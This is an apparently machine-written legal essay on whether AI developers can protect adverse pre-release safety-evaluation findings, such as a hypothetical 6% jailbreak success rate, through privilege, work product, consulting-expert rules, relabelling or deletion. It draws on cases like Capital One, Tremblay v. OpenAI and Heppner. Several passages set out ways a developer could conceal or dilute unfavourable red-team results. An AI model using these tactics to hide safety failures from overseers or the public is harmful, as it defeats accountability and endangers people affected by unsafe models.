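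The Experian decision is more favorable to companies claiming privilege. Experian had a legal duty to investigate breaches, and its contract with T-Mobile also required it to investigate and repair them. The plaintiffs argued that it had hired Mandiant to meet those duties. Judge Guilford still protected Mandiant's report, because Experian's lawyers had ordered it with litigation in mind and the company had not given the full report to its own incident response team. He reasoned that the team would have received the full report if it had been mainly for repairs. Mandiant had also studied Experian's systems in 2013, but he regarded that as separate work and did not rule that the 2013 report was privileged.

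The timing also helped Experian. It announced the breach on October 1, 2015 and was sued the next day, and Mandiant finished its report at the end of the month. The plaintiffs could obtain the same server images that Mandiant had studied and hire their own expert, and the expense of doing so did not override the protection.

An AI developer that followed Experian's example would have to keep an evaluator's full findings from its safeguards team, or have a separate test done for that team.

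In these rulings, the judges disagreed about how much a company must prove. Guilford accepted the lawyers' declarations and the restricted circulation as good evidence that Mandiant would otherwise have written a different report. Trenga wanted to see an actual difference in the work. His approach, under which D is most likely to lose, seems closer to the rule's wording, since a report sent only to lawyers can still contain exactly what the engineers would have ordered.

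### When a company later uses the findings for business

A more recent appeals ruling is more favorable to companies. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, hired two law firms to investigate after federal prosecutors implicated it in a bribery scheme in July 2020 and its share price fell 45% in a day. Shareholders sued and demanded all the materials from the investigations. The trial court ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that FirstEnergy had used the results for business decisions such as whether to keep certain employees.

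The Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy Corp* (2025) overturned that order. The judges held that both protections depend on why the company sought the work, not on what it later did with the results. FirstEnergy had received criminal subpoenas, and within weeks it faced eight civil suits and several regulatory investigations. The shareholders conceded that FirstEnergy would not have investigated without the Justice Department's case. The judges thought few companies in such a crisis would lack business reasons for wanting legal advice.

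The FirstEnergy ruling conflicts less than it seems to with the Capital One and Clark Hill rulings, which counted later business use against the company. Judges Trenga and Boasberg treated circulation as evidence of the original purpose, which was hardly in doubt in FirstEnergy's case. FirstEnergy's investigators were also lawyers assessing criminal and civil liability, whereas Mandiant and Duff & Phelps were security firms explaining how a break-in had happened.

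A developer could rely on the Sixth Circuit's decision if it ordered a test because of a lawsuit and then used the results to repair its safeguards. The repair alone should not defeat the protection. But the decision does not protect a test ordered to decide whether to release a model. The court's rulings bind federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California.

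### The dominant-purpose test in England and Australia

English courts use a stricter purpose test than "because of". English litigation privilege applies only if a party reasonably has adversarial proceedings in view and those proceedings are the document's dominant purpose. Once it applies, however, no showing of need can override it.

The House of Lords adopted the test in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a case with facts similar to those of a safety evaluation. A collision killed a railway worker, and his widow asked for the railway's internal accident report. According to its heading, the report was for the board's solicitor. But the report was also meant to help prevent further accidents, and the judges found that purpose at least as important as preparing for a claim, so the railway had to hand it over. D would very likely have to hand over E's report too, because D needs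 it to decide whether the model is safe to release.

*SFO v ENRC* (2018) is more favourable to companies. After a whistleblower accused ENRC, a mining company, of corruption, the company had lawyers and forensic accountants investigate. The Serious Fraud Office, a British prosecutor, later demanded the interview notes and the accountants' work. The trial judge ordered ENRC to disclose most of it, partly because the company had not known enough at the time to expect a prosecution. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that a large company often has to investigate before it can tell whether proceedings are likely, and that it can have proceedings in view while still uncertain. The court also held that work done to avoid a prosecution can be privileged, as can work done to defend one.

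That is nearly the opposite of Mehalchick's reasoning about Rutter's. An English developer could therefore claim privilege for a test it ordered after a credible accusation, even if it did not yet know whether the accusation was true. The accusation would still be necessary, because ENRC was investigating specific alleged crimes and expected the authorities to take an interest. A developer that tests every new model has no comparable allegation or expectation.

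Australian courts have applied a dominant-purpose test to breach reports, and two companies have lost privilege claims because of what they had told the public. In 2022, a breach at the telecommunications company Optus exposed data on nearly ten million customers. Optus announced that Deloitte would carry out an independent review, which its chief executive said would help the company learn from the attack and rebuild trust. When customers sued, Optus claimed that the review's dominant purpose had been legal. A Federal Court judge rejected the claim in 2023, and the Full Federal Court dismissed Optus's appeal in 2024. The review had several purposes, and Optus had not proved that legal advice was the dominant one.

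The health insurer Medibank likewise failed to establish privilege over three Deloitte reports on its own 2022 data breach. In March 2025, Justice Helen Rofe found that Medibank had also wanted the reports to reassure the public and satisfy the financial regulator, which had taken a close interest in the review. She upheld privilege over work by other consultants, whose role was more closely tied to the lawyers' advice.

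These cases show a risk for AI developers that publicize outside testing of their models. If D's public summary presents E's work as an independent check on safety, D will have trouble convincing a court that the work was mainly for its lawyers. An American judge could also infer from the summary that it was not, even though the US test is different.

### Tests that the lawyers run themselves

Consultants or investigators did the technical work in all these disputes, but in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* the plaintiffs' lawyers did the testing themselves. Authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Before suing, their lawyers asked ChatGPT about the books, and they attached some of its answers to the complaint. OpenAI wanted the remaining prompts and answers, including those that had produced nothing useful to the authors.

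In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman largely granted OpenAI's request, ordering the authors to produce the testers' account information, all the prompts and outputs, and documentation of the testing process, according to eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024). He accepted that the tests were work product but regarded them as mostly factual, and he found that the authors had given up the protection by using some of the results in their complaint. The authors suggested that OpenAI could run its own tests. Illman answered that OpenAI could not replicate theirs without the exact settings and prompts, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025).

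District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order in August. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes her reasoning that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained the lawyers' opinions about how to question ChatGPT. That made them opinion work product, which an opponent can obtain through waiver only if the lawyers' thinking is at issue and the need is compelling, and OpenAI had shown neither. The plaintiffs still had to disclose the prompts, outputs and settings behind the results in their complaint, as Bloomberg Law reported, but not the unsuccessful tests.

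The reasoning is convincing for the prompts but less so for the outputs. A lawyer's choice of question can reveal a theory of the case, but ChatGPT's answer is not a lawyer's opinion. Martínez-Olguín might reply that an answer often reveals the question. That would justify withholding the text of the answers, but not necessarily the number of failed attempts.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose lawyers for a victim tested D's model and put 18 successful attacks in their complaint. If they had made 300 attempts, the success rate would be 6%, but if they had made 30,000, it would be 0.06%. D could learn how they obtained the 18 successes without learning which rate was correct. OpenAI raised much the same objection when it alleged that the authors had cherry-picked. A developer could use the ruling in the same way, by having its lawyers run many tests for a lawsuit and relying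 only on those that went well.

The ruling remains useful authority for lawyers who test AI systems, and later decisions have left it standing. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) still presented it that way in April 2026. A month later, the Workday ruling, from the same federal district, used a related idea to protect bias tests that the company's lawyers had shaped, although that ruling concerned legal advice. In *Heppner*, the judge refused work-product protection for the defendant's exchanges with a chatbot because the defendant had consulted it on his own initiative, not at his lawyers' direction.

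D could likewise cite *Tremblay* only if L's lawyers had written E's prompts to test a theory of liability in an expected lawsuit.

### The running case without a lawsuit

Suppose first that nobody has sued D or threatened to. L hires E, E finds the 6% failure rate, and D reads the report before deciding on release. A year later, a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital's network, and the hospital sues D.

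D's claim to work-product protection should fail because the court looks at the situation when E wrote the report, and D had only a general worry about lawsuits then. The hospital can also easily argue from D's safety policy that D would have ordered the test anyway. If D had a standing contract with E to test each new model, or paid E from its safety budget, its position would be close to Capital One's.

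The engagement letter would not help D, because it states that the work will help L give legal advice, which is not the same as preparing for litigation. D would have to rely on attorney-client privilege instead, and would face all the difficulties over E's role and the report's purpose.

### The running case with a lawsuit pending

Now suppose that someone used D's previous model to attack the hospital, and the hospital sued D before L hired E. The new model uses the same safeguards. D can show that it faced a real claim, but it still has to show that the lawsuit was the reason for the test.

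If E makes its usual 300 pre-release attempts and sends the results to the team that decides on release, D's claim should still fail in a court that follows the Capital One ruling, because the lawsuit would have changed only the name at the top of the engagement letter. An English court would probably reject the claim too, because the release decision was at least as important a reason for the testing as the litigation.

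D would have a much stronger claim if it used the separate tracks that law firms recommend. Another evaluator would run the usual pre-release test, and L would hire E only to study the attack described in the hospital's complaint, testing the old model with prompts that L had helped to choose. E would report only to L. A court could then compare the two reports and see that E's would not have existed without the lawsuit. D's claim would resemble Target's, and *FirstEnergy* would support that claim if D later used findings from E's report to improve the safeguards.

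Even then, the hospital could try to show a substantial need for E's logs. Its chances would depend largely on whether it could run an equivalent test. Target's and Experian's opponents could study copies of the same computer systems, but the hospital would need the old model with the filters and settings D used at the time, and D may have withdrawn or changed any of these. If D had kept everything and gave the hospital's expert access, a judge would probably tell the hospital to do its own testing. If D had deleted the old version, E's logs might be the only record of how it behaved, and the case for ordering D to produce them would be strong. The judge would still have to remove L's opinions about the lawsuit, but those don't include the number of successful attacks.

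## Whether findings can be reclassified after the fact

After an evaluator reports an adverse finding, the developer may try to get more legal protection for it. Most attempts fail in court, because a document's legal status depends mainly on who created it and why. The important exception is that a party who hired an expert for a lawsuit can often withdraw them as a witness after an unwelcome result.

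In the running case, L hired E before the test. Suppose instead that D's safety team hired E directly, and that L first heard of the test when the 6% result arrived.

### Sending an existing report to a lawyer

Suppose a developer forwards an evaluator's report to its lawyer and asks what to do about it. The request and the lawyer's answer are both privileged, but forwarding the report does not make it privileged, because the evaluator wrote it for the safety team.

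Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, applied this rule to documents that a criminal defendant had made with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a company executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence after he learned that he was the target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers argued that he had made them to get legal advice and had later shared their contents with counsel, but conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff held that unprivileged communications do not become privileged when a client shares them with a lawyer.

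The case was about a defendant's use of a chatbot, not a safety evaluation. Rakoff also ruled against Heppner because Claude is not a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to third parties. But the rule about sharing is much older than chatbots and does not depend on how the client made the document, so it would apply equally to E's report.

Rakoff added that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, the chatbot might arguably have counted as their agent under the *Kovel* rule. It therefore matters a great deal whether the lawyer's instruction comes before the work. L could hire E now to repeat the 300 attempts, and D could try to claim privilege over the second report. The first report would remain open to discovery, and its adverse findings would probably be much the same as those in the second, unless D had repaired the safeguards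 in the meantime.

Rakoff's refusal of work-product protection is easier to dispute. He relied largely on the fact that Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work, but the federal rule also covers documents that a party prepares for itself. In 2021 another judge in the same district protected a party's documents without requiring proof that a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff considered that decision and rejected it. If the other judge was right, D could protect a test that its own engineers ran because of an expected lawsuit. D would still have to show that it expected the lawsuit when it ordered the test, so sending E's finished report to L would add no protection under either judge's view.

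### Having a lawyer rewrite the report

A Scottish employment dispute tested whether a report becomes privileged once lawyers have revised it. Prasun Chakraborty, a researcher at the University of Dundee, accused his line manager of bullying and racial abuse. The university asked a professor, Niamh Nic Daeid, to investigate, and she delivered her report on 28 February 2022. The next day the university asked outside solicitors to review it. They proposed changes, which she approved in June, and she also made some of her own. The university then gave the employment tribunal the revised version, with a note on the first page saying it had amended the report "following independent legal advice". Chakraborty asked for the original.

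In *University of Dundee v Chakraborty*, the university conceded that the original report was not privileged when Nic Daeid wrote it. It argued that the report became privileged later, because anyone who compared it with the amended version could work out what the solicitors had advised. Lord Fairley (2022) rejected this argument. He held that the solicitors' advice and any version they amended for the litigation were privileged, but the original was not. He gave the example of a solicitor who copies a few documents from a client's unprivileged file to prepare a defence. Comparing the copies with the file might reveal the solicitor's thinking, but that would not make the whole file privileged. He also doubted that comparing the two versions of the report would reveal much, since nobody had explained how to tell the solicitors' changes from Nic Daeid's.

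Scotland's Court of Session dismissed the university's further appeal in 2023. According to Scottish Legal News' *Inner House rules comparing versions of documents made before and after legal*, Lord Carloway accepted that confidentiality generally extends to material from which a reader could work out legal advice. But the advice could not have influenced a report written before the solicitors gave it. Readers could guess at the advice only because the university had announced that the changes were made because of it. Travers Smith's *The University of Dundee v Chakraborty* notes that the decision binds employment tribunals throughout the UK. It does not bind American courts, though Rakoff's reasoning leads to the same result.

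Suppose L replaces E's sentence "18 of 300 attempts succeeded" with "the safeguards resisted the great majority of attempts". Both sentences are true. But a plaintiff could still obtain the original and show a jury which fact D had removed, which would leave D worse off than if L had not changed the sentence. Chakraborty similarly argued that the lawyers' changes cast doubt on the investigation's neutrality.

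Even if the lawyer had hired the evaluator from the start, rewriting the findings would add no protection. Whether the first version was privileged would depend on the circumstances when the evaluator wrote it.

### Claiming privilege late

The plaintiffs in OpenAI's copyright litigation wanted to know why it had deleted two training datasets made from pirated books. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the deletion to "non-use", then claimed privilege when the plaintiffs sought evidence about that reason. In July 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion (Stein, 2026).

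Magistrate Judge Wang objected to what she called a "moving target" and ordered OpenAI to produce the messages. Judge Stein reversed her in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that OpenAI had not changed its position on whether the legal advice was privileged. However, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that he had called OpenAI's wavering "not a good look" at a hearing in January.

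OpenAI therefore kept the privilege despite its inconsistency. But the dispute was over legal advice, which is privileged from the moment a lawyer gives it. The ruling would help D if D had been slow to claim privilege over L's memo, though it would not help with a report that E wrote for D's engineers.

### Moving an expert from witness to consultant

In US lawsuits, an expert who will testify must usually give the other side a written report. A party can also hire a consulting expert for the litigation, who advises its lawyers in private and is not expected to testify. Federal Rule 26(b)(4)(D) ordinarily bars an opponent from discovering the facts a consulting expert knows or the opinions they hold. Because the rule covers facts as well as opinions, it protects test results better than ordinary work-product protection does. Apart from a provision for medical examinations, the opponent can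 overcome this protection only by showing "exceptional circumstances" that make it impracticable to get facts or opinions on the same subject elsewhere.

A party that dislikes its own expert's result therefore has a reason to turn a witness into a consultant. In *Dameron v. Mercy Hospital & Medical Center*, Justice Garman (2020) allowed this change under Illinois's version of the rule. Alexis Dameron claimed that a hospital had damaged her nerves by positioning her badly during surgery. Her lawyers named a doctor, David Preston, as a witness who would test her nerves and testify about the results. Nearly eight weeks after he did the test in June 2017, Dameron withdrew him as a witness and refused to hand over his report or the test data.

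The Illinois Supreme Court sided with Dameron. The trial was almost a year away, and the hospital could not have relied on the report because it had never received it. The hospital argued that it should at least get the objective data, but the court held that the rule protected the data too. The court also declined to speculate about Dameron's motive. Garman reasoned that even if Dameron was hiding a bad result, the hospital could ask for its own examination.

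Courts disagree about whether findings can be reclassified once the opponent has read the report. In a fraud case against James Koenig, the former finance chief of Waste Management, Koenig's economist calculated that news of his accounting methods had cut the company's share price by $3.22. Koenig did not use the economist when the jury was deciding liability, so the Securities and Exchange Commission played a video of the economist's deposition. Judge Easterbrook (2009) approved this in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Koenig*, reasoning that a witness cannot become a secret consultant after the other side has received his report and questioned him.

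Seven years earlier, a magistrate judge surveyed the cases in *Callaway Golf Company v. Dunlop Slazenger Group Americas* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2002) and found that courts generally allowed the change even after disclosure. One reason for allowing it is that neither side should benefit from work the other paid for. Easterbrook's position seems stronger, because there is little confidentiality left to protect once the opponent has the report. The disagreement remained unsettled in *West v. Bell Helicopter Textron* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2017), where a company withdrew its engineer's new report three days before his deposition. The judge did not have to resolve it because the engineer was still going to testify, so the other side could question him.

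D cannot use the consulting-expert rule to hide the original 6% result, because the safety team hired E to test a model before release, not to help with a lawsuit. The Delaware court recognised that an opponent may be able to discover facts and opinions that an expert developed before the lawsuit. If a hospital later sued D over an attack and L then hired E as a consultant, E's new work for L would be protected, but the hospital could still seek the old report.

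The result could be different if the lawsuit came first. Suppose L names E as a witness, E runs 300 attempts for the case and finds the 6% failure rate, and L withdraws E before giving the hospital the report. A court that followed *Dameron* would probably let D withhold both the report and the logs. As with work product, the hospital's best argument would be that D no longer had the version E tested. The Illinois rule's drafters gave a similar example of exceptional circumstances, an object that one side's expert had destroyed in testing. Their other example, a field in which the parties had already hired all the experts, could matter for a specialised safety test that few people know how to run.

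### Calling a result preliminary, invalid or out of scope

Labeling E's report "preliminary" would not protect it from discovery. Federal Rule 26(b)(4)(B) (reproduced by CustomsMobile) protects drafts of the report that a testifying expert must provide in a lawsuit, but E's report to the safety team and E's test logs are not such drafts.

Labels matter more outside court, where they affect whether D's managers, customers and regulators take the finding seriously. It is hard to tell an honest correction from a rule change made to remove a bad result. Outsiders cannot see a developer's motives, but they can check when it set the rule for a valid result, whether it applied the rule evenly, and whether it kept the original finding.

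The best evidence of an honest correction is a rule written down before the test. If E's test plan said that an attack succeeds only when the model gives working instructions, D can fairly ask E to remove successes that do not meet that standard. If D proposes the standard only after seeing the 6%, it could have picked one that produces a pass. A late rule may still be right, because nobody can foresee every software fault or scoring error. But D should have to show that the fault or error was real without relying on the improved result.

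The same rule should apply to results that favour the developer. In the earlier example, D brought the rate down to 1.7% by showing that 13 of the 18 successes were useless to an attacker. Reviewing the successes alone can only lower the rate, so someone should also check the 282 attempts that E scored as failures. If two of them contain working instructions, the total rises to seven, or 2.3%, and the result is adverse again. D should also recheck any earlier test that passed under the same scoring method.

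Keeping the original report lets other people check the correction. D would preserve E's first report and the logs, and record who changed each score, when and why. Without these records, an outsider could not tell whether the 13 results D changed were scoring mistakes or real failures.

None of these signs is conclusive. D could write a broad rule in advance, such as one allowing it to discard any result it considered "unrepresentative", and follow it faithfully, but the rule would leave so much to D's judgement that it would barely constrain D. The signs are most useful together, and a developer that fails all of them deserves little benefit of the doubt.

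"Preliminary" is an honest description if the test is unfinished and E is going to finish it. If E had planned 1,000 attempts, 300 would be an interim count, but it would be the only result if nobody ever ran the other 700. D's limit allows at most 20 successes in 1,000, so the model would meet it only if those 700 attempts produced no more than two further successes. D should not release the model in the hope that they will produce so few.

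The label "out of scope" can also be accurate. Suppose D's limit applies only to attacks written in English, and some of E's successful prompts were in other languages. D could properly exclude all non-English attempts, successful or not, from the rate it compares with the limit. But D would still know that some of those attacks work, and in a lawsuit over one of them, that knowledge would matter more than whether the attempt counted towards the limit.

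Koenig put some real figures in misleading categories. In 1995 Waste Management made a one-time gain of $160 million on another company's shares. Koenig used it to offset ordinary operating expenses, so investors saw higher operating profits and could expect them to continue. D could do something similar by combining E's 300 attempts with 1,200 easy automated ones that all failed. The combined rate would be 18 in 1,500, or 1.2%. Every number would be correct, but the rate would no longer measure how well the safeguards resist a skilled attacker, which is what D had hired E to find out.

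### Marking a finding as a trade secret

Marking E's report as a trade secret might limit who reads it, but would not take it out of a lawsuit. Federal Rule 26(c) lets a judge, for good cause, order that a trade secret or other confidential research "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way".

The trade-secret claim is also much stronger for some parts of the report than for others. A description of how D's filters work could help a competitor, and the 18 successful prompts could help an attacker. The 6% figure would help neither much, and it isn't a trade secret merely because D may find it embarrassing. The disclosure laws determine how far trade-secret claims justify redactions in reports to regulators and the public.

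### The duty to preserve evidence

A developer that cannot reclassify a finding may be tempted to delete it. US courts require anyone who can reasonably foresee a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence. The law firm Perkins Coie says the same duty applies when a company expects a government investigation. The company must then take reasonable steps to keep the evidence, which can include switching off software that automatically deletes old files.

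Federal Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the rule with its drafting committee's notes. A judge first asks whether the party had a duty to keep the information, whether it failed to take reasonable steps, and whether anyone can restore or replace what it lost. If the information is gone and the loss harms the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to cure the harm, such as excluding some of the party's evidence or letting both sides tell the jury about the loss.

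A judge can impose the severe penalties for lost evidence only with proof that the party intended to keep the information from its opponent. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that destroyed it. Gross negligence is not enough, because a careless company may lose evidence that would have helped it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can also be a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

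The date a lawsuit became foreseeable is often hard to determine. Legal Reader, citing the New York Daily News, notes that OpenAI deleted its two book datasets in 2022, a year before it faced any copyright suit. OpenAI may still have had a duty to keep them, because a company can foresee a suit long before anyone files it.

If D deleted E's logs before release under a routine schedule, with no particular reason to expect a claim, Rule 37(e) would probably not apply, even if D's own safety policy required it to keep the logs. According to the committee's notes, breaking a separate retention rule does not by itself prove a breach of the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. That duty therefore leaves a serious gap for safety testing, since a developer may be free to destroy an adverse finding in the months before anyone gets hurt.

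Once D learns that someone has used its model to attack a hospital, it should expect a claim and keep the logs, the report and, if it reasonably can, the version of the model that E tested. If D deleted the logs the following week, after an engineer had pointed out the 6% figure, a judge could easily infer that it meant to keep them from the hospital.

The duty to preserve evidence also makes it harder for D to claim work-product protection for E's report. To do so, D must say that it expected litigation when it ordered the test. It would then struggle to explain why it was free to delete the logs a month later. If D says instead that it did not expect litigation, it undermines its claim to protection.

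Deleting D's copy may not remove the evidence, because E may have kept its own. The hospital could get the logs from E, and the judge would then have no loss to remedy under Rule 37(e). But the hospital could still ask D's staff why they deleted their copy.

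## How privilege is waived or overridden

A developer can lose the legal protection for an evaluation even if the protection was valid at the start. It waives the privilege if it shows the report to an outsider or relies on it in court. A judge can also refuse to honour the privilege if the client used a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Suppose that a court has accepted L's arrangement with E, and that E's report, the test logs and L's memo all start out protected.

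### Showing the report to outsiders

A developer that voluntarily sends the evaluator's report to a bank considering the model will probably lose attorney-client privilege over the report, because the privilege depends on confidentiality. Most courts will treat the privilege as waived as to everyone, not just the bank. A confidentiality agreement with the bank usually doesn't prevent this.

Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege because its purpose is to stop an opponent from exploiting the other side's preparation for a lawsuit. Showing the material to a neutral outsider does little to help an opponent, so waiver generally requires disclosure to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary much more likely to get the material. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), Dow Chemical had shown its independent auditor, Deloitte, documents about tax litigation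 it expected. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the protection survived because Deloitte was not a potential opponent in that litigation and had a duty to keep its client's information confidential.

Sending the report to the bank would probably waive D's attorney-client privilege but not any work-product protection. This would help D little, because a routine pre-release test rarely qualifies as work product.

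Accidental disclosures are easier to repair. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which Congress enacted in 2008, a party that hands over a protected document by mistake in a federal case keeps the protection if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. Lawyers call this clawing the document back.

### What the public summary puts at risk

If D's public summary states only that outside experts tested the safeguards and that D repaired the weaknesses they found, the summary should not waive privilege. A similar question arose in the District of Columbia's consumer-protection lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to teenagers. In a 2021 interview, a Meta executive had denied that the company commissioned research and then hid findings it disliked. The District argued that Meta could not say this publicly and then use privilege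 to withhold documents that contradicted it. Williams rejected this argument in October 2025, in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, because the executive had revealed no communication with a lawyer and the District had not alleged that Meta made the statement to gain an advantage in litigation.

A more detailed summary is riskier. If D publishes that 18 of E's 300 attempts succeeded, it can hardly claim that the figure is confidential. It might still keep the rest of the report privileged. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a lawyer had described conversations with his client, Claus von Bülow, in a book about the case. The federal appeals court in New York held that publication waived the privilege only for what the book revealed, because nobody had used the conversations in court. On that reasoning, D would lose privilege over the 6% figure, but E's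 explanation of it and the logs would stay privileged.

If the hospital sues and D cites the summary to show that it was careful, D may lose protection for related material. A party may not use part of a protected document to support its case and keep from its opponent the parts needed to check it. When a party intentionally discloses protected material in a federal case, Rule 502 extends the waiver to undisclosed material on the same subject that "ought in fairness to be considered together" with it. If D tells the jury that only three of 300 attempts got through in E's retest, the hospital could fairly ask for the earlier report and both sets of logs, because the jury cannot judge the repair without knowing what D had to repair.

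The developer can lose protection for the evaluator's report and logs by publishing the summary, mainly if it then uses the summary as a defence. It can avoid doing so by denying negligence and leaving the hospital to prove it. The summary itself is public and has no protection. The lawyer's memo is safer than the report and logs, since the developer would be relying on the evaluator's measurements and not on the lawyer's advice. The developer would put the memo at risk if it claimed that, after consulting the lawyer, it believed it could lawfully sell the model.

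### OpenAI's deleted datasets

OpenAI made much the same choice in the dispute over its deleted book datasets. An employee had downloaded the books in 2018 from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated copies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Magistrate Judge Wang's view that the lawyers' messages about the deletion were "likely probative of willfulness". Wilful infringement carries higher damages.

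Apart from her complaint about OpenAI's shifting privilege claims, Wang had two grounds for finding a waiver. She thought OpenAI's letters had disclosed a reason it claimed was privileged by giving "non-use" as the explanation. She also thought that by denying wilful infringement, OpenAI was in effect arguing that it had acted in good faith, so the authors were entitled to see what it had believed.

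Judge Stein rejected both grounds when he reversed her order. The term "non-use" revealed no legal advice. Denying wilfulness also differs from claiming good faith. The authors must prove wilfulness, which can raise damages to $150,000 per work, whereas a defendant must prove good faith, which may reduce them to $200. OpenAI had said it would not present a good-faith defence. It can still use other facts to contest wilfulness, but no witness may testify that its staff thought they were acting lawfully. OpenAI said its earlier letters were meant to tell the authors that the datasets were gone, not to list every reason.

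The reversal helps developers, but OpenAI kept the messages privileged by giving up a defence that might have saved it a great deal of money. A developer whose best evidence of care is a privileged evaluation would likewise have to give up using that evaluation in its defence to keep it privileged.

### Sharing a report with the government

A developer may want to show an adverse finding to government testers without giving it to everyone who might sue. Keeping the privilege against other people after such a disclosure is called selective waiver, and nearly all US appeals courts that have considered it have rejected it.

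The main case for a California developer is *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), which arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and businessman, worked with the heirs of Superman's creators. A lawyer who had worked for him took copies of confidential documents and sent them to DC Comics, the heirs' opponent. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate. They subpoenaed the documents and promised not to give them to private parties unless a law or court order required it. Toberoff handed them over, and DC Comics then asked for everything the prosecutors had received.

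The Ninth Circuit held that Toberoff had waived the privilege by giving the documents to prosecutors. The judges reasoned that the privilege exists to make clients candid with their lawyers, and that selective waiver would only make them more candid with the government. The prosecutors' promise of confidentiality did not preserve the privilege. The subpoena did not make the disclosure involuntary, because Toberoff had asked for the investigation and never objected to producing the documents.

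The exception is *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified, a metals company, had hired a law firm to investigate whether it had bribed its customers' buyers. It later gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When one of those customers sued and asked for the report, the Eighth Circuit held that giving it to the SEC had waived privilege only in a limited way. The court worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them. The decision binds federal courts in seven central states, and no other appeals court has adopted its broad rule.

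Rule 502 did not change this. Its drafters considered a provision on selective waiver but left it out. The rule does limit how far a waiver extends, so giving E's report to a federal agency would not automatically expose L's memo or other documents on the subject. That limit does not cover disclosures to a foreign government's testers. A federal judge can also order that disclosures connected with a pending case do not waive privilege in that case or any other, but D cannot get such an order before release because it has no pending case.

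The majority rule gives D a reason to keep quiet. Suppose government testers who rely on voluntary cooperation ask whether D knows of any weakness in the safeguards. If D sends them E's report, they can check the repair, but the hospital can later demand the same report. D can lawfully send nothing and keep its privilege. A cautious lawyer would tell D to give the testers the model and let them look for the weakness themselves. They might well find it, but they would spend scarce time repeating E's work and could miss it in a few days of testing.

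It is uncertain how often the risk of waiving privilege deters companies from sharing protected documents. In 2006 the Tenth Circuit ruled against Qwest, a telephone company that had given federal investigators more than 220,000 pages of such documents. Nearly every appeals court to consider selective waiver, which would let a company share documents with the government and keep them privileged against others, had already rejected it. Qwest shared its documents despite those rulings, and the judges took this as a sign that companies would cooperate anyway. But Qwest was under investigation and hoped for leniency. A developer that volunteers a bad result to testers with no power to punish it has no leniency to gain, so the risk of waiver probably deters AI developers more than it deterred Qwest.

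Courts generally treat an investigating agency as an adversary, so giving it work product waives that protection too. A purely technical tester without enforcement powers may not count as an adversary, so if D's report were work product, D could perhaps share it with that tester without waiving protection. A law requiring disclosure could also protect D better than volunteering the report would, since compelled disclosure generally does not waive privilege if the holder objected.

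### The crime-fraud exception

Privilege does not cover communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. This exception depends on the client's purpose, so it can apply even if the lawyer was innocent.

The party seeking the documents must usually show probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the exception applies. Stein, following the New York appeals court, required probable cause to believe both that the communication itself furthered the crime or fraud and that the client intended it to. The Ninth Circuit requires more in civil cases. Under *In re Napster* (2007), the party must show that the exception more likely than not applies. The party usually hasn't seen the documents, so the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Zolin* (1989) that a judge may read them in private on a weaker showing than disclosure requires.

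If D asks L whether the 6% rate creates legal liability, D is seeking ordinary legal advice, however damaging the answer. But if D knows that the 6% rate is accurate and has L draft a letter assuring the bank that fewer than 2% of attacks succeed, the drafts further a fraud. The exception should not apply if D honestly believed, even mistakenly, that E had scored 13 of the attempts wrongly.

The exception also depends on timing. Wang had found that it did not cover OpenAI's messages about deleting the datasets, because any crime of downloading pirated books was already over, and Stein upheld that part of her order. The authors also argued that OpenAI had destroyed evidence, but both judges found too little factual support for this. OpenAI had recovered copies of the datasets and produced them, though the authors contend that the copies are incomplete. In a separate copyright suit against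 Meta, Magistrate Judge Hixson (2025) likewise refused to apply the exception to a document that Meta created after the alleged crime. Timing would help D less if it were still selling the model on a false claim, because the fraud would be ongoing.

### Research directed by tobacco lawyers

The tobacco industry is the best-documented example of lawyers controlling safety research. American cigarette makers funded science through the Council for Tobacco Research, which they presented to the public as independent. Scientists advised on the council's ordinary grants, but the companies' lawyers chose its "special projects", partly to find evidence and expert witnesses for lawsuits.

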